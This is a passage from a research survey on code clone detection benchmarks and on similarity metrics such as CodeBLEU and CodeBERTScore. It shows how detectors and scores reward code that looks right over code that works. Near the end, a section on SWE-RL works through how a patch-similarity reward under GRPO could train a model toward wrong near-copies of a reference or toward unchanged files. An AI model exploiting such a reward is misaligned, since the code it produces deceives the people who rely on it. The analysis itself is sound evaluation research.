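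ASTNN's result may be partly due to how it was trained. According to the paper, the data for its final round of training came from the equivalent pairs. If that round contained no inequivalent pairs, the network had no examples of what to reject. The labels are also uncertain because they depend on how the three students read the code, and the students initially disagreed on 296 pairs before settling them by discussion. *CodeWalk* (2026), which reuses the dataset to build a benchmark, reruns every pair on tests generated by two other methods and keeps only the pairs whose labels both methods confirm.

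Many of the inequivalent pairs are also not close look-alikes. Inoue (2026), in *Impact of Identifier Names and Syntactic Similarity on LLM-Based Type-4 Clone Detection*, measured the similarity of each pair's syntax trees. The score is 1 minus the number of nodes one would have to add, delete or change to turn one tree into the other, divided by the size of the larger tree. Only 205 of the 852 inequivalent pairs (24%) scored 0.75 or more, compared with 47% of the equivalent pairs. The closest look-alikes are missing because Higo kept only one of any group of methods that became identical once their variables had the same names.

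In this dataset, resemblance is a modest clue that two methods are equivalent. Inoue's counts imply that a rule accepting every pair with a tree similarity of at least 0.5 would accept 76% of the equivalent pairs and 52% of the inequivalent ones, for an accuracy of 65.4%. That is slightly better than either neural network, although this threshold, like theirs, was chosen with knowledge of the correct answers.

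## Why do trained clone detectors rely on how code looks?

A trained clone detector learns whatever separates the clones in its training data from the non-clones. In most collections, the non-clones are programs for different tasks, such as copying a file and sorting a list. The code's vocabulary is often enough to tell such programs apart, so a detector can fit the data well even if its output doesn't depend on whether a program works.

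Suppose a detector is trained on correct solutions to many exercises. Two solutions to the same exercise form a clone pair, and two solutions to different exercises form a non-clone pair. Because every solution is correct, two programs do the same thing exactly when they solve the same exercise. The detector can therefore label every training pair correctly just by recognising the exercise, perhaps from the `%` that programs for the greatest common divisor usually contain. This also works on test pairs from the same collection. It fails only on incorrect attempts at the exercise, such as the broken `gcd` that returns `b`, which the detector would accept.

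In addition, the two pieces of code in most clone pairs from BigCloneBench, the usual source of training data for Java, don't do the same thing.

### The construction of BigCloneBench

Svajlenko, Roy and colleagues released BigCloneBench in 2014 to measure how many known clones a detector finds. Its Java methods come from about 25,000 open-source projects. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul describe how the team built it.

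The builders chose 43 common tasks. For each one they wrote a brief specification, such as "copies a file", and one or more example methods. They then searched the projects for methods containing certain terms. For copying a file, these included `getChannel`, `FileUtils.copyFile`, and `read` together with `write`. The searches found 77,933 candidate methods in total.

Human judges read the candidates one at a time and decided whether each performed the task. For 88% of the methods, only one judge made this decision. Under the instructions, a method counted even if it also performed "additional related or unrelated tasks". For example, a method that uploads a file to a server counts both as copying a file and as connecting to a server.

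The judges never compared two methods. Instead, the builders formed the pairs automatically, so that any two methods accepted for the same task became a clone pair. With *n* such methods, that gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Copying a file has 6 example methods and 3,084 accepted candidates, which make

3,090 × 3,089 / 2 = 4,772,505

clone pairs. A non-clone pair consists of an example method and a candidate that the judges rejected for the same task. For copying a file, there are 6 × 34,018 = 204,108 of these. Across all tasks, BigCloneBench has about 8.9 million clone pairs and 288,000 non-clone pairs.

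Finally, a program sorted the clone pairs into types. It removed comments and differences in layout, replaced names and literal values with placeholders, and measured how much code the two methods in each pair still had in common. The table shows the resulting bands. The percentages come from *Assessing and Improving an Evaluation Dataset for Detecting Semantic Code Clones* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) and are for an early version with ten tasks.

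| Band | Code in common | Share of clone pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | all, apart from layout and comments | 0.46% |
| Type-2 | all, once placeholders replace names and values | 0.06% |
| Very strongly Type-3 | 90% or more | 0.05% |
| Strongly Type-3 | 70% to 90% | 0.19% |
| Moderately Type-3 | 50% to 70% | 1.01% |
| Weakly Type-3 or Type-4 | less than 50% | 98.23% |

In the version with 43 tasks, 95.3% of the clone pairs are still in the weakest band. Researchers have widely used these pairs as examples of semantic clones. But a pair is in this band only because a judge accepted each method separately and the two methods share less than half their code. Nobody had checked whether the two methods did the same thing overall.

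Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul checked 406 pairs from this band, covering all 43 tasks. Each judged every pair independently, counting it as a clone only if the two methods had the same main purpose. They estimate that 93.9% of the pairs in the band are not clones by this definition, with a 95% confidence interval of 91.5% to 96.2%. They initially disagreed on 42 pairs, but even if all of these were clones, the estimate would still be 84.4%. Only 10 of the 211 sampled pairs for copying a file were clones, and none of the 44 for creating zip files were.

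The estimate would be lower under a looser definition that required only some shared task. But some labels are wrong under any definition. Both researchers found that 219 of the 779 methods in the sample didn't perform their assigned task at all. One method that BigCloneBench lists as transposing a matrix calculates the distances between points, and another generates a random graph.

The researchers also reviewed 179 papers that used BigCloneBench as a dataset. They concluded that the wrong labels could weaken claims in 128 of these papers about detecting semantic clones. They blame the problem on researchers reusing the dataset for a purpose its builders had not intended.

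### A score of 0.98 for accepting everything

BigCloneBench has so many more clone pairs than non-clone pairs that a useless detector can get an excellent score. The released version, whose counts differ slightly from those above, contains 8,584,153 clone pairs and 279,032 non-clone pairs. A detector that accepts every pair finds all the clones, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the share of clones among all the pairs:

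8,584,153 / 8,863,185 ≈ 0.969

Its F1 score is therefore

2 × 0.969 × 1 / (0.969 + 1) ≈ 0.984

Published detectors typically score between 0.90 and 0.98, but it is not quite fair to compare these scores directly with the score for accepting every pair. Most of the published results come from subsets with a larger share of non-clones, where accepting every pair scores lower. If half the pairs are clones, accepting them all scores only 0.67, so the detectors must have learned something that separates clones from non-clones.

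### Identifier names

Detectors can often tell clones from non-clones by the names in the code. One widely used subset, made for a detector called TBCCD, contains 9,134 methods from the ten-task version. It labels any two methods for different tasks as a non-clone pair, and about 14% of its pairs are clones. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul object that some of these non-clone labels are wrong too, since a method for one task may also perform another. Labelling pairs this way also makes most of the non-clones easy to recognise, because methods for different tasks tend to use different names.

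Yu and colleagues measured this difference. They listed the 20 most common names for each task and compared the lists for every two tasks, *X* and *Y*, using the Jaccard similarity:

*J*(*X*, *Y*) = |*X* ∩ *Y*| / |*X* ∪ *Y*|

The overlap between two lists is the number of names that appear in both divided by the number that appear in at least one. The average was 0.038, so two tasks typically shared only one or two of their 20 names. For example, methods that compute a hash use `MessageDigest` and `digest`, while methods that connect to a server use `FTPClient` and `login`. The builders' keyword search probably made the tasks' names differ more by missing methods that performed the same task using other names.

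The researchers then built a deliberately crude detector. It records which names and kinds of statement a method contains, but not their order or how they fit together. It turns this list into an embedding with a single layer of arithmetic and compares the embeddings of two methods by cosine similarity. They tested it on the BigCloneBench subset and on OJClone, a set of clone pairs made from student solutions to C programming exercises.

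| Detector | F1 on BigCloneBench | F1 on OJClone |
|---|---|---|
| Crude detector | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| ASTNN | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| TBCCD | 0.95 | 0.99 |

On BigCloneBench, the crude detector did as well as ASTNN, which reads syntax trees. It did much worse on OJClone, where names are less informative because students reuse names like `i` and `j` in every exercise. The average Jaccard similarity there was 0.469, roughly what two programs with 20 names each would have if they shared 13.

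In *A Comparison of Code Embeddings and Beyond*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern with a neural network that read code as plain text. The network scored 0.940 on BigCloneBench, compared with 0.939 for ASTNN, but only 0.410 on OJClone, where it missed most of the clones.

These results show that names are enough to do well on BigCloneBench, but not that other detectors rely on them. Yu and colleagues tested whether other detectors do by replacing many of the names with placeholders. According to Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, the F1 scores of three detectors trained on the original code, including ASTNN and TBCCD, fell by 16% to 27% on the renamed code. But when the detectors were trained on the renamed code, they performed well on both versions. So the detectors could use other information, but came to depend on names when the training data made names useful.

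High scores on OJClone don't show that a detector recognises correct programs either. The non-clone pairs in OJClone are solutions to different exercises, so a detector only needs to recognise the exercise from names or code structure. ASTNN scored 0.98 on OJClone, but on Higo's pairs of near-equivalent methods it did barely better than accepting every pair.

### How one embedding model can look both excellent and useless

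Embedding models not trained on clone labels also score very differently from one collection to another. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul tested seven of them on six collections other than BigCloneBench, most of which were made from programming-contest or student solutions. One of them, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, had F1 scores between 0.93 and 1.00 on all six collections, but it did barely better than chance in Kapoor and Khan's test with mutants.

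Much of the gap arises because the non-clones in most of the six collections are solutions to a different problem, whereas the mutants are near-copies of a correct solution to the same problem. A model that recognises the problem but not the error will do very well on those collections and badly on the mutants.

The two tests also differ in that Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul compared programs with other programs, not with descriptions in words, and chose the best threshold for each collection after seeing the labels. But these differences can't be the main explanation, because the model nearly always ranked a correct program first once Kapoor and Khan removed the mutants.

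The same effect appears in a tool that involves no training at all. NiCad tidies up the layout of two fragments, replaces names and values, and measures their longest common sequence. Heinze (2026), in *Zero-shot Evaluation of Deep Learning for Java Code Clone Detection*, ran it on four collections:

| Collection | Non-clones | NiCad's precision |
|---|---|---|
| SemanticCloneBench | answers to different programming questions | 1.00 |
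| ProjectCodeNet | solutions to different contest problems | 1.00 |
| SeSaMe | methods that people rated as dissimilar | 1.00 |
| Higo's dataset | methods that passed each other's tests | 0.62 |

Accepting every pair in Higo's dataset would give a precision of 0.61, so resemblance as NiCad measures it was almost no help in identifying clones there. The perfect scores are based on few reported pairs, since NiCad found only 2% of the clones in the first two collections. Still, the results suggest that close resemblance is good evidence of a match when the non-matching programs are unrelated, but very weak evidence when they look alike and behave differently.

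This also helps explain why Li and colleagues reduced false acceptances by training on hard negatives. Once the non-clones included incorrect programs that looked like correct ones, a detector could no longer classify every training pair correctly by appearance alone.

BigCloneBench seems to be an exception, because the untrained embeddings did poorly on it even though most of its non-clones are not near misses. On a balanced version of the TBCCD subset, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored only 0.72, while accepting every pair would score 0.67. The wrong labels are a likely reason. A detector trained on the collection can learn to count any two methods full of file-copying names as clones, but an embedding that was not trained on the labels can't learn this rule. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul caution that the embedding scores alone can't rule out other explanations, such as harder pairs, so they also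 checked a sample by hand.

### Tasks missing from the training data

A detector that has learned to recognise particular tasks should do worse on tasks it has never seen. Standard tests don't reveal this because they split the pairs of programs at random, so the same tasks appear in both training and testing. Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* that all nine leading detectors they reviewed had been tested this way.

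They retested three of them: CodeBERT, ASTNN and CodeGrid, which arranges the tokens on a grid and processes them like an image. They made a balanced version of BigCloneBench with 23 tasks, trained each detector on 22 and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every task. They also trained the detectors on the balanced version and tested them on SemanticCloneBench, whose clones are answers to the same question on Stack Overflow, and did the reverse. The table gives the F1 scores.

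| Detector | Same tasks in training and testing | New task | BigCloneBench to SemanticCloneBench | SemanticCloneBench to BigCloneBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| ASTNN | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| CodeGrid | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Half the pairs in each of the last three tests are clones, so a detector that accepted every pair would again score 0.67, the same as CodeGrid scored on new tasks. In the last two columns, the detectors classified between 48.7% and 52.1% of the pairs correctly, no better than chance. After training on BigCloneBench, ASTNN accepted 96% of the clones in SemanticCloneBench, but also more than 98% of the non-clones, which were answers to unrelated questions.

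The scores in the first column come from the original papers, which used other subsets of BigCloneBench. The change of subset doesn't explain the drop, because the detectors scored at least 0.925 on the balanced version when the same tasks appeared in training and testing. Differences in coding style may explain some of the loss between collections, but not the loss on new tasks within BigCloneBench.

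Heinze found much the same with five trained detectors, including CodeBERT. Their F1 scores fell by about 41% on average when he trained them on BigCloneBench and tested them on the four collections in the previous table. On Higo's dataset, CodeBERT found 97% of the equivalent pairs, but its precision was only 0.62, about what it would get by accepting every pair.

Kitsios and colleagues also tested three general language models, including GPT-4o, by giving each one an example of a clone pair and one of a non-clone pair. F1 fell by only 3 points on average when the examples came from a different task than the test pair. The scores were low either way, between 0.59 and 0.70, although the same models scored 0.95 to 0.99 on the student exercises that OJClone comes from.

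The wrong labels in BigCloneBench probably explain part of this contrast, since a model loses points for correctly rejecting a mislabelled pair. Kitsios and colleagues saw this happen when they examined 37 file-copying pairs that BigCloneBench listed as clones but their contrastively trained version of ASTNN had rejected. In 33 of these pairs, the two methods had different main purposes. In one, for example, the second method copied a file but also installed a security certificate.

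### Rewriting code without changing what it does

If a detector relies on appearance, it should also fail when a program's appearance changes but its behaviour doesn't. In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 51 kinds of edit, such as renaming a variable, replacing `5` with `(5+0)`, or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. They rewrote the second program in each test pair using every edit that applied to it. To check that the edits didn't change behaviour, they compared the original and rewritten versions of 383 Google Code Jam programs on 1,821 inputs and found no differences.

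After the rewriting, CodeBERT's F1 score on the Google Code Jam pairs fell from 0.94 to 0.20, and the share of clones it recognised fell from 93% to 16%. Its answer changed from right to wrong on 24.0% of the pairs and from wrong to right on only 1.1%. These errors are mostly false rejections rather than acceptances of wrong look-alikes, but reliance on appearance can cause both.

Just renaming 15 identifiers in one program made CodeBERT reject all 21 clone pairs that included that program, though it had accepted all 21 before.

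Some edits made CodeBERT mistake unrelated programs for clones. In another program, the researchers added arithmetic that has no effect, such as replacing `i` with `i * 1`. CodeBERT correctly rejected 277 of the 283 non-clone pairs that included this program before the edit, but only 205 after it. The published precision and recall imply that, with all the edits combined, the share of non-clones it accepted rose from about 1% to about 11%.

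Most other trained detectors had the same weakness. Xu and colleagues tested ten of them on up to three collections. In 25 cases a detector began with an F1 score above 0.90, and in 21 of these it lost at least 10 points. Reordering statements or operands had little effect, while replacing or adding code lowered scores much more. On Google Code Jam, four prompted language models lost between 8 and 41 points, while every trained detector lost at least 52.

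CodeBERT's performance also fell partly because it reads only about the first 400 tokens of each rewritten program, and many of the edits make programs longer. It missed 15.8% of the previously recognised clones that the edits pushed over this limit, compared with 8.8% of similar ones that stayed within it. Truncation does not explain the errors on programs that CodeBERT could read in full.

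## Do scores that compare code with a reference solution tell right programs from wrong ones?

Researchers who compare code-writing models often score each program by its resemblance to a reference solution, especially when they have no tests to run. The best-known metrics are BLEU, CodeBLEU and CodeBERTScore. *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2025) found 93 papers from 2021 to 2025 that used CodeBLEU in their evaluations. Programs that pass their tests tend to score higher than programs that fail. But a wrong program one edit away from the reference usually scores higher than a correct program written another way.

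### What each score measures

BLEU comes from machine translation, where it compares a machine's translation with a human's. Applied to code, it counts the sequences of one to four consecutive tokens that the candidate shares with the reference:

BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*ₙ is the share of the candidate's *n*-token sequences that also occur in the reference. BP is a penalty for short candidates. It equals 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise, where *r* and *c* are the lengths of the reference and the candidate.

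Changing `s = 0` to `s = 1` in the summing function `total` leaves 1 of its 19 single tokens, 2 of 18 pairs, 3 of 17 triples and 4 of 16 sequences of four without a match in the reference solution. The wrong program's BLEU score is therefore 0.85.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, added three terms designed for code:

CodeBLEU = *α* × BLEU + *β* × BLEU_weight + *γ* × Match_ast + *δ* × Match_df

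BLEU_weight compares only single tokens and gives keywords such as `for` and `return` five times the weight of other tokens. Match_ast is the share of the reference's subtrees, ignoring leaves, that also occur in the candidate's syntax tree. Match_df makes the same comparison for data flow, which records where each variable gets its value. It replaces variable names with standard ones, so renaming variables doesn't change the Match_df score.

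Ren and colleagues show why comparing data flow helps, using two functions that differ only in whether they return `x` or `y`. Their BLEU score is 95 out of 100 and their syntax trees match perfectly, but their data flow differs. The data-flow term should also lower the score of the broken `gcd`, which returns the wrong variable.

It doesn't detect the errors in `total`. The variable `s` gets its value from the same places whether the loop adds or subtracts, and the starting number is not a variable. Comparing syntax trees doesn't detect them either, because the formula removes the leaves, including numbers and operators. It would detect `return s` being moved inside the loop, since that changes how the statements nest. The table applies the published formulas with all four weights at 0.25.

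| Term | `s = 1` (wrong) | `s -= x` (wrong) | Variables renamed (right) | `return sum(xs)` (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.24 |
| BLEU_weight | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Match_ast | 1 | 1 | 1 | below 1 |
| Match_df | 1 | 1 | 1 | below 1 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.70 | below 0.67 |

Only the two token-matching terms fall for the wrong programs, and they fall far more for the correct rewrites. Ren and colleagues recommend weights of 0.1 for each token-matching term and 0.4 each for the tree and data-flow terms, which agreed better with human ratings. With those weights, both wrong programs score 0.98.

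CodeBERTScore replaces exact matches with embeddings. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2023), in *CodeBERTScore*, run each program through a version of CodeBERT, together with the task description, to get one embedding per token. They drop the description and most punctuation but keep arithmetic operators. Each remaining token is then paired with the token in the other program whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to its own:

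precision = average, over the candidate's tokens, of the best match in the reference

recall = average, over the reference's tokens, of the best match in the candidate

The final score combines precision and recall, either as F1 or as F3, which gives recall more weight. This lets `math.sqrt(x)` partly match `x ** 0.5`, although the two share almost no text. A wrong operator counts as only one token in an average. `total` has about 14 tokens without punctuation, so if 13 matched perfectly and the changed one matched nothing, the average would be 13/14, or 0.93. Even unrelated programs score about 0.76 in C++ and 0.78 in Java.

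### Correlation with passing tests

Ren and colleagues checked CodeBLEU against human ratings, not tests. Ten programmers rated the output of several systems from 1 to 5, and the correlation between their ratings and CodeBLEU was between 0.97 and 0.98 on three tasks. Each correlation compares the average scores of only three or four systems. The results therefore show that CodeBLEU ranked those systems in roughly the right order, which is much easier than telling whether a particular program works.

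Zhou and colleagues did use tests. They took programs that OpenAI's Codex model had written for HumanEval, translated into several languages, and measured agreement between each score and the test results with Kendall's tau:

*τ* = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

A pair of programs for the same task is concordant if the one that passes has the higher score, and discordant if it has the lower one. A score unrelated to correctness would have a *τ* of about 0. In *MATCH*, Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement on Codex programs for the same benchmark and got similar values.

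| Language | CodeBLEU, 2023 | CodeBERTScore, 2023 | CodeBLEU, 2025 | CodeBERTScore, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Python | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| JavaScript | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| C++ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

By this formula, a *τ* of 0.42 means that CodeBERTScore gave a higher score to the working program in 71% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. It did better than CodeBLEU but still ranked more than a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order.

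*On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (Naik, 2024), a later study of newer models, found a much weaker link. It scored the output of ten models on HumanEval and on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The correlation between CodeBERTScore and passing the tests was 0.162. With about 4,200 programs, this is far too large to be chance, but the score accounts for less than 3% of the variation in test results. A simple count of the character changes needed to match the reference did slightly better, at 0.186.

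Different methods probably explain part of the gap between the two studies. Zhou and colleagues compared only programs for the same task, whereas Naik pooled all the tasks, so differences between tasks could obscure the result. But Naik's results also include cases where CodeBERTScore ranks models wrongly. On HumanEval, StarChat2-15B solved 36.6% of the tasks and had an average CodeBERTScore of 0.50, while CodeLLaMA-13B solved 1.8% and averaged 0.71.

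CodeBLEU also has trouble telling right programs from wrong ones when the programs are harder. *CONCUR* (2026) tested models on concurrent code, in which several parts of a program run at once. Correct programs had a higher median CodeBLEU (0.536) than incorrect ones, but the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. Most models averaged between 0.45 and 0.58, including two that scored 0.47 to 0.50 while passing very few tests.

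### Why a useful correlation can hide the failure

Dristi and Dwyer tested the scores on near-copies. They drew 100 pairs from PIE, a collection that matches slow programs with faster versions that do the same thing. For comparison, they made 100 pairs of programs that solve different problems. They then replaced the comparison pairs with 100 pairs in which one program was a mutant of the other and gave a different output on every one of about 1,000 generated inputs. They repeated the procedure ten times and averaged the scores.

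The table also includes CrystalBLEU, a version of BLEU that ignores the most common token sequences, and CodeScore, a trained metric.

| Score | Same behaviour, rewritten for speed | Different problems | Mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| CodeScore | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

All four scores are higher for the equivalent programs than for the unrelated ones, so any of them would look useful in a test that used only the first two columns. But they are even higher for the mutants, which never produced a right answer.

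The correlations in the previous tables come from pools that mix easy and hard cases. Suppose that a task has one correct program, written differently from the reference, and four wrong ones. Three of the wrong programs are hopeless and look nothing like the reference, while the fourth is a near-copy with a wrong operator. The score puts the correct program above the three and below the near-copy, so

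*τ* = (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5

This correlation is higher than CodeBLEU's in any of the four languages, yet a score that behaved this way would get every near-copy wrong. The correlation depends on how many of the wrong programs are near-copies, and that share will probably grow as models improve and make fewer gross mistakes.

In a separate test, Dristi and Dwyer used 1,000 pairs of equivalent programs. A measure of correctness should give every pair the same score, but CodeBLEU and CodeBERTScore gave higher scores to pairs that looked more alike, with rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.88. CodeScore's correlation was weaker, at 0.35.

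### Training a metric on test results

CodeScore depends less on how code looks because its training labels come from running code. Dong, Ding and colleagues (2023) motivate the metric in *CodeScore* with a bubble sort that fails to run because of one wrong character. CodeBLEU gives this program 0.884 and a correct rewrite 0.265.

The metric is a neural network trained to predict the share of tests that a program passes. Its training data came from programs that several models had written for APPS, a set of programming problems. Each program was run on the tests for its problem, an average of 181 per problem. The network scores a program without running it, and it can take the reference solution, the task description or both as input.

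When given both inputs, CodeScore had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the share of tests that new APPS programs actually passed, compared with 0.18 for CodeBERTScore and 0.15 for CodeBLEU. On HumanEval programs, which were not in the training data, CodeScore's correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.33 for CodeBLEU.

These are large gains, but the APPS figure shows little about whether CodeScore accepts correct programs, because only 0.11% of the test programs passed every test. The correlation mostly reflects how well CodeScore ranks wrong programs by how wrong they are. The HumanEval figure is better evidence, since about 16% of those programs passed every test.

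On near-copies, CodeScore did little better than the older formulas. Dristi and Dwyer built a benchmark called LoCaL from 2,652 mutants and 465 rewrites for speed, and labelled each with the share of generated inputs on which it agreed with the original. CodeScore's average error was 0.08 on a sample of 854 pairs from its own test data and 0.75 on LoCaL. The likely reason is the same as for trained clone detectors. None of the 854 pairs combined very high resemblance with very different behaviour, and the training data may have lacked such pairs too.

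Adding such pairs to the training data made CodeScore much more accurate on them. Dristi and Dwyer retrained it on about 2,000 examples, a small fraction of the original set. The average error on LoCaL programs kept out of training was 0.46 when none of the examples came from LoCaL, 0.22 when a tenth did, and 0.07 when all did, while the error on CodeScore's own data rose only from 0.44 to 0.48.

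However, nearly all the programs in LoCaL that look most like the reference are broken, and nearly all the less similar ones work. As with GPTCloneBench, a network could do well by giving low scores to any program that closely resembles the reference. Testing the network on correct close copies, such as programs with renamed variables, would show whether it does this.

### Dropping the reference

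A grader can also avoid rewarding resemblance to a reference solution by not using one. In *CODE-DITING*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models to read a task description and a program, reason about the code in words, and judge whether it is correct. The training data was 17,000 examples of such reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. They kept only examples in which DeepSeek-R1's verdict agreed with the tests, and used equal numbers of right and wrong programs. CODE-DITING grades each program by reasoning through it seven times and taking the majority verdict.

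They tested it on 2,952 programs that four small models wrote for three benchmarks. The table gives averages over the benchmarks. The Matthews correlation is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for random ones.

| Grader | Accuracy | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 0.834 | 0.632 |
| CODE-DITING (7 billion) | 0.806 | 0.565 |
| GPT-4o | 0.795 | 0.497 |
| CODE-DITING (1.5 billion) | 0.767 | 0.476 |
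| Always giving the more common verdict | 0.669 | 0 |

The larger CODE-DITING model beat GPT-4o and nearly matched its teacher with about 1% of the parameters. However, the published figures imply that it accepted about 20% of the wrong programs on HumanEval, 31% on MBPP and 23% on BigCodeBench, whose more realistic tasks call many software libraries. These wrong programs were ordinary failed attempts, not near-copies chosen to be hard, so the results don't show how the model would do on the mutants that CodeScore failed on.

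### Cost and editing effort

Similarity scores remain in use partly because they take much less time and work than running tests. Dong and colleagues needed 26 seconds to compute BLEU for their APPS test programs. From the ratios they report, CodeBERTScore took about 12 minutes and CodeScore about 19, while running all the tests took about six days. Tests also need someone to write them, an environment with the right libraries, and a sandbox in case the code does damage. Ghoummaid and colleagues point out that testing is especially hard for languages such as Verilog and COBOL, which have few tests and tools.

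A small test suite can also do worse than CodeScore. The original APPS suites, with about 13 tests per problem, had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the full suites, compared with 0.70 for CodeScore.

Another argument is that pass or fail is too crude. A program with one wrong operator may still save a programmer time, and *PROBE* (2026) therefore uses CodeBLEU to measure how close a failed program is to a correct one. Naik's results support this use. CodeBERTScore correlated (*τ* = 0.72) with the character similarity between a program and its reference, a common stand-in for editing effort.

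That stand-in has an obvious flaw, though. The `sum` version of `total` is far from the reference but needs no editing. A wrong starting value takes one keystroke to fix, but somebody has to find it first.

In *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) score repair effort from 0, for a program not worth saving, to 5, for one that is ready to use, without measuring distance from a reference. A program with an off-by-one error or a swapped operator gets at most 2, while a working program gets at least 3, however badly written it is. CodeBLEU would often score the faulty program higher. But Wang and colleagues also found that similarity formulas beat language-model judges at rating qualities other than behaviour, such as readability. Resemblance to well-written code may be a fair guide to those qualities.

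Many researchers now report similarity only alongside tests. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026), for example, uses passing tests as its main measure and CodeBLEU as a supplement, because correct programs can differ in how closely they match the reference. In research on recovering source code from compiled programs, where CodeBLEU's components are still common, *SoK* (2026) found that 16 of 22 papers also ran the recovered code.

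## What happens when a model is trained to resemble the reference solution?

Training a model is a harder test of a similarity score than comparing finished models, because in training the score shapes what the model writes. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attempts more likely, so over thousands of tasks it amounts to a search for whatever scores well, including any wrong programs that the score overrates.

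A model trained this way could therefore learn to write code that resembles the reference solution but is wrong. So far, one model has become much better at fixing real bugs, and others have become slightly better or worse. None of the studies below reports a model that learned to write such code, but none tested for this directly.

### The SWE-RL reward

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained a model to fix bugs in real projects by rewarding resemblance to the developers' own fixes. The team, mostly at Meta, collected pull requests, which are changes that developers propose to a project on the website GitHub. For training, they selected accepted changes that fixed a bug described in a linked report. The model receives the report and the full text of the relevant files, and it replies with edits. A program turns the edits into a patch, a list of lines to remove and lines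 to add, and compares it with the developers' patch:

reward = −1, if the reply is not in the required format

reward = similarity of the two patches, from 0 to 1, otherwise

The similarity comes from `difflib`, the Python module that scored the variants of `total`. No code runs during training, which avoids the work of testing real projects.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, for 1,600 steps. At each step it made 16 attempts at each of 32 bugs. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the attempts at the same bug with one another. It turns each reward *r* into an advantage:

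*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

GRPO makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

In a group of two, suppose that one attempt is wrong and scores 0.95, like the version of `total` that subtracts, and that the other is right and scores 0.47, like the version that calls `sum`. The mean is 0.71 and each score is 0.24 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.24:

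(0.95 − 0.71) / 0.24 = +1

(0.47 − 0.71) / 0.24 = −1

The update makes the wrong program more likely and the right one less likely. The size of the gap between the scores doesn't matter in a group of two, since scores of 0.95 and 0.94 would also give +1 and −1. Some versions of GRPO, including the one in *SWE-Ladder* (2026), calculate the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the group size. The advantages here would then be about +0.71 and −0.71, so the update would still favor the wrong program.

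### Why the reward compares patches and not files

Most bug fixes change only a small part of a file. If the reward compared whole files, a model could score almost perfectly by doing nothing. Take a file of 1,000 lines in which the developers replaced one line. The unchanged file shares 999 lines with the fixed one, so its ratio, counted in lines, is

2 × 999 / (1,000 + 1,000) = 0.999

A correct fix can score lower than leaving the file unchanged. If the fix replaces the faulty line with two new lines, the file has 1,001 lines, 999 of which match the developers' version, and the ratio is 1,998/2,001, or 0.9985. In a group of two, GRPO would then give the unchanged file an advantage of +1 and the correct fix −1. Comparing patches instead of whole files avoids this problem, because a model that changes nothing produces an empty patch, which shares no text with the developers' patch.

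Nepal, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*, measured the effect on real code. They asked three models to repair 203 C and C++ functions with known security flaws and used CodeBLEU to compare each result with the developers' repaired function. An unchanged copy of the flawed function scored higher than any of the models. The models were small, with at most 6.7 billion parameters, which made them easier to outscore, but a copy that repairs nothing should still have come last. When Nepal and colleagues scored only the edited region, the unchanged copy got exactly zero, but some patches that merely deleted code still got considerable credit.

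Comparing patches does not solve the problem of incorrect code that resembles the reference solution. A patch lists the lines it removes as well as the lines it adds, so any patch that edits the same line as the developers' patch shares some text with it. If the new line is also correct except for one operator, the two patches are nearly identical.

### What the SWE-RL model learned

The strongest evidence for similarity rewards is that the model trained with this one fixed 41.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues. Researchers check each fix by running the project's tests. The result was the best published at the time for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters, and slightly above the 38.8% that GPT-4o had reached with a similar procedure. Wei and colleagues had excluded the projects in SWE-bench from the training data.

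Tests contributed to the 41.0%, but only after training. For each issue, the model wrote 500 patches as well as tests meant to reproduce the bug. The system ran the patches on those tests and on the project's existing ones, then submitted the patch that performed best. With 20 patches per issue instead of 500, the result was 33.6%. This procedure can reject some patches that resemble the reference solution but behave incorrectly, so the 41.0% is weaker evidence about the reward than a single-attempt score would be.

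Wei and colleagues also tested single attempts, telling each model which files to edit. They compared the SWE-RL model with the original Llama and with a version they had fine-tuned on worked examples made from the same kind of pull requests.

| Model | Replies in the correct format | Issues fixed |
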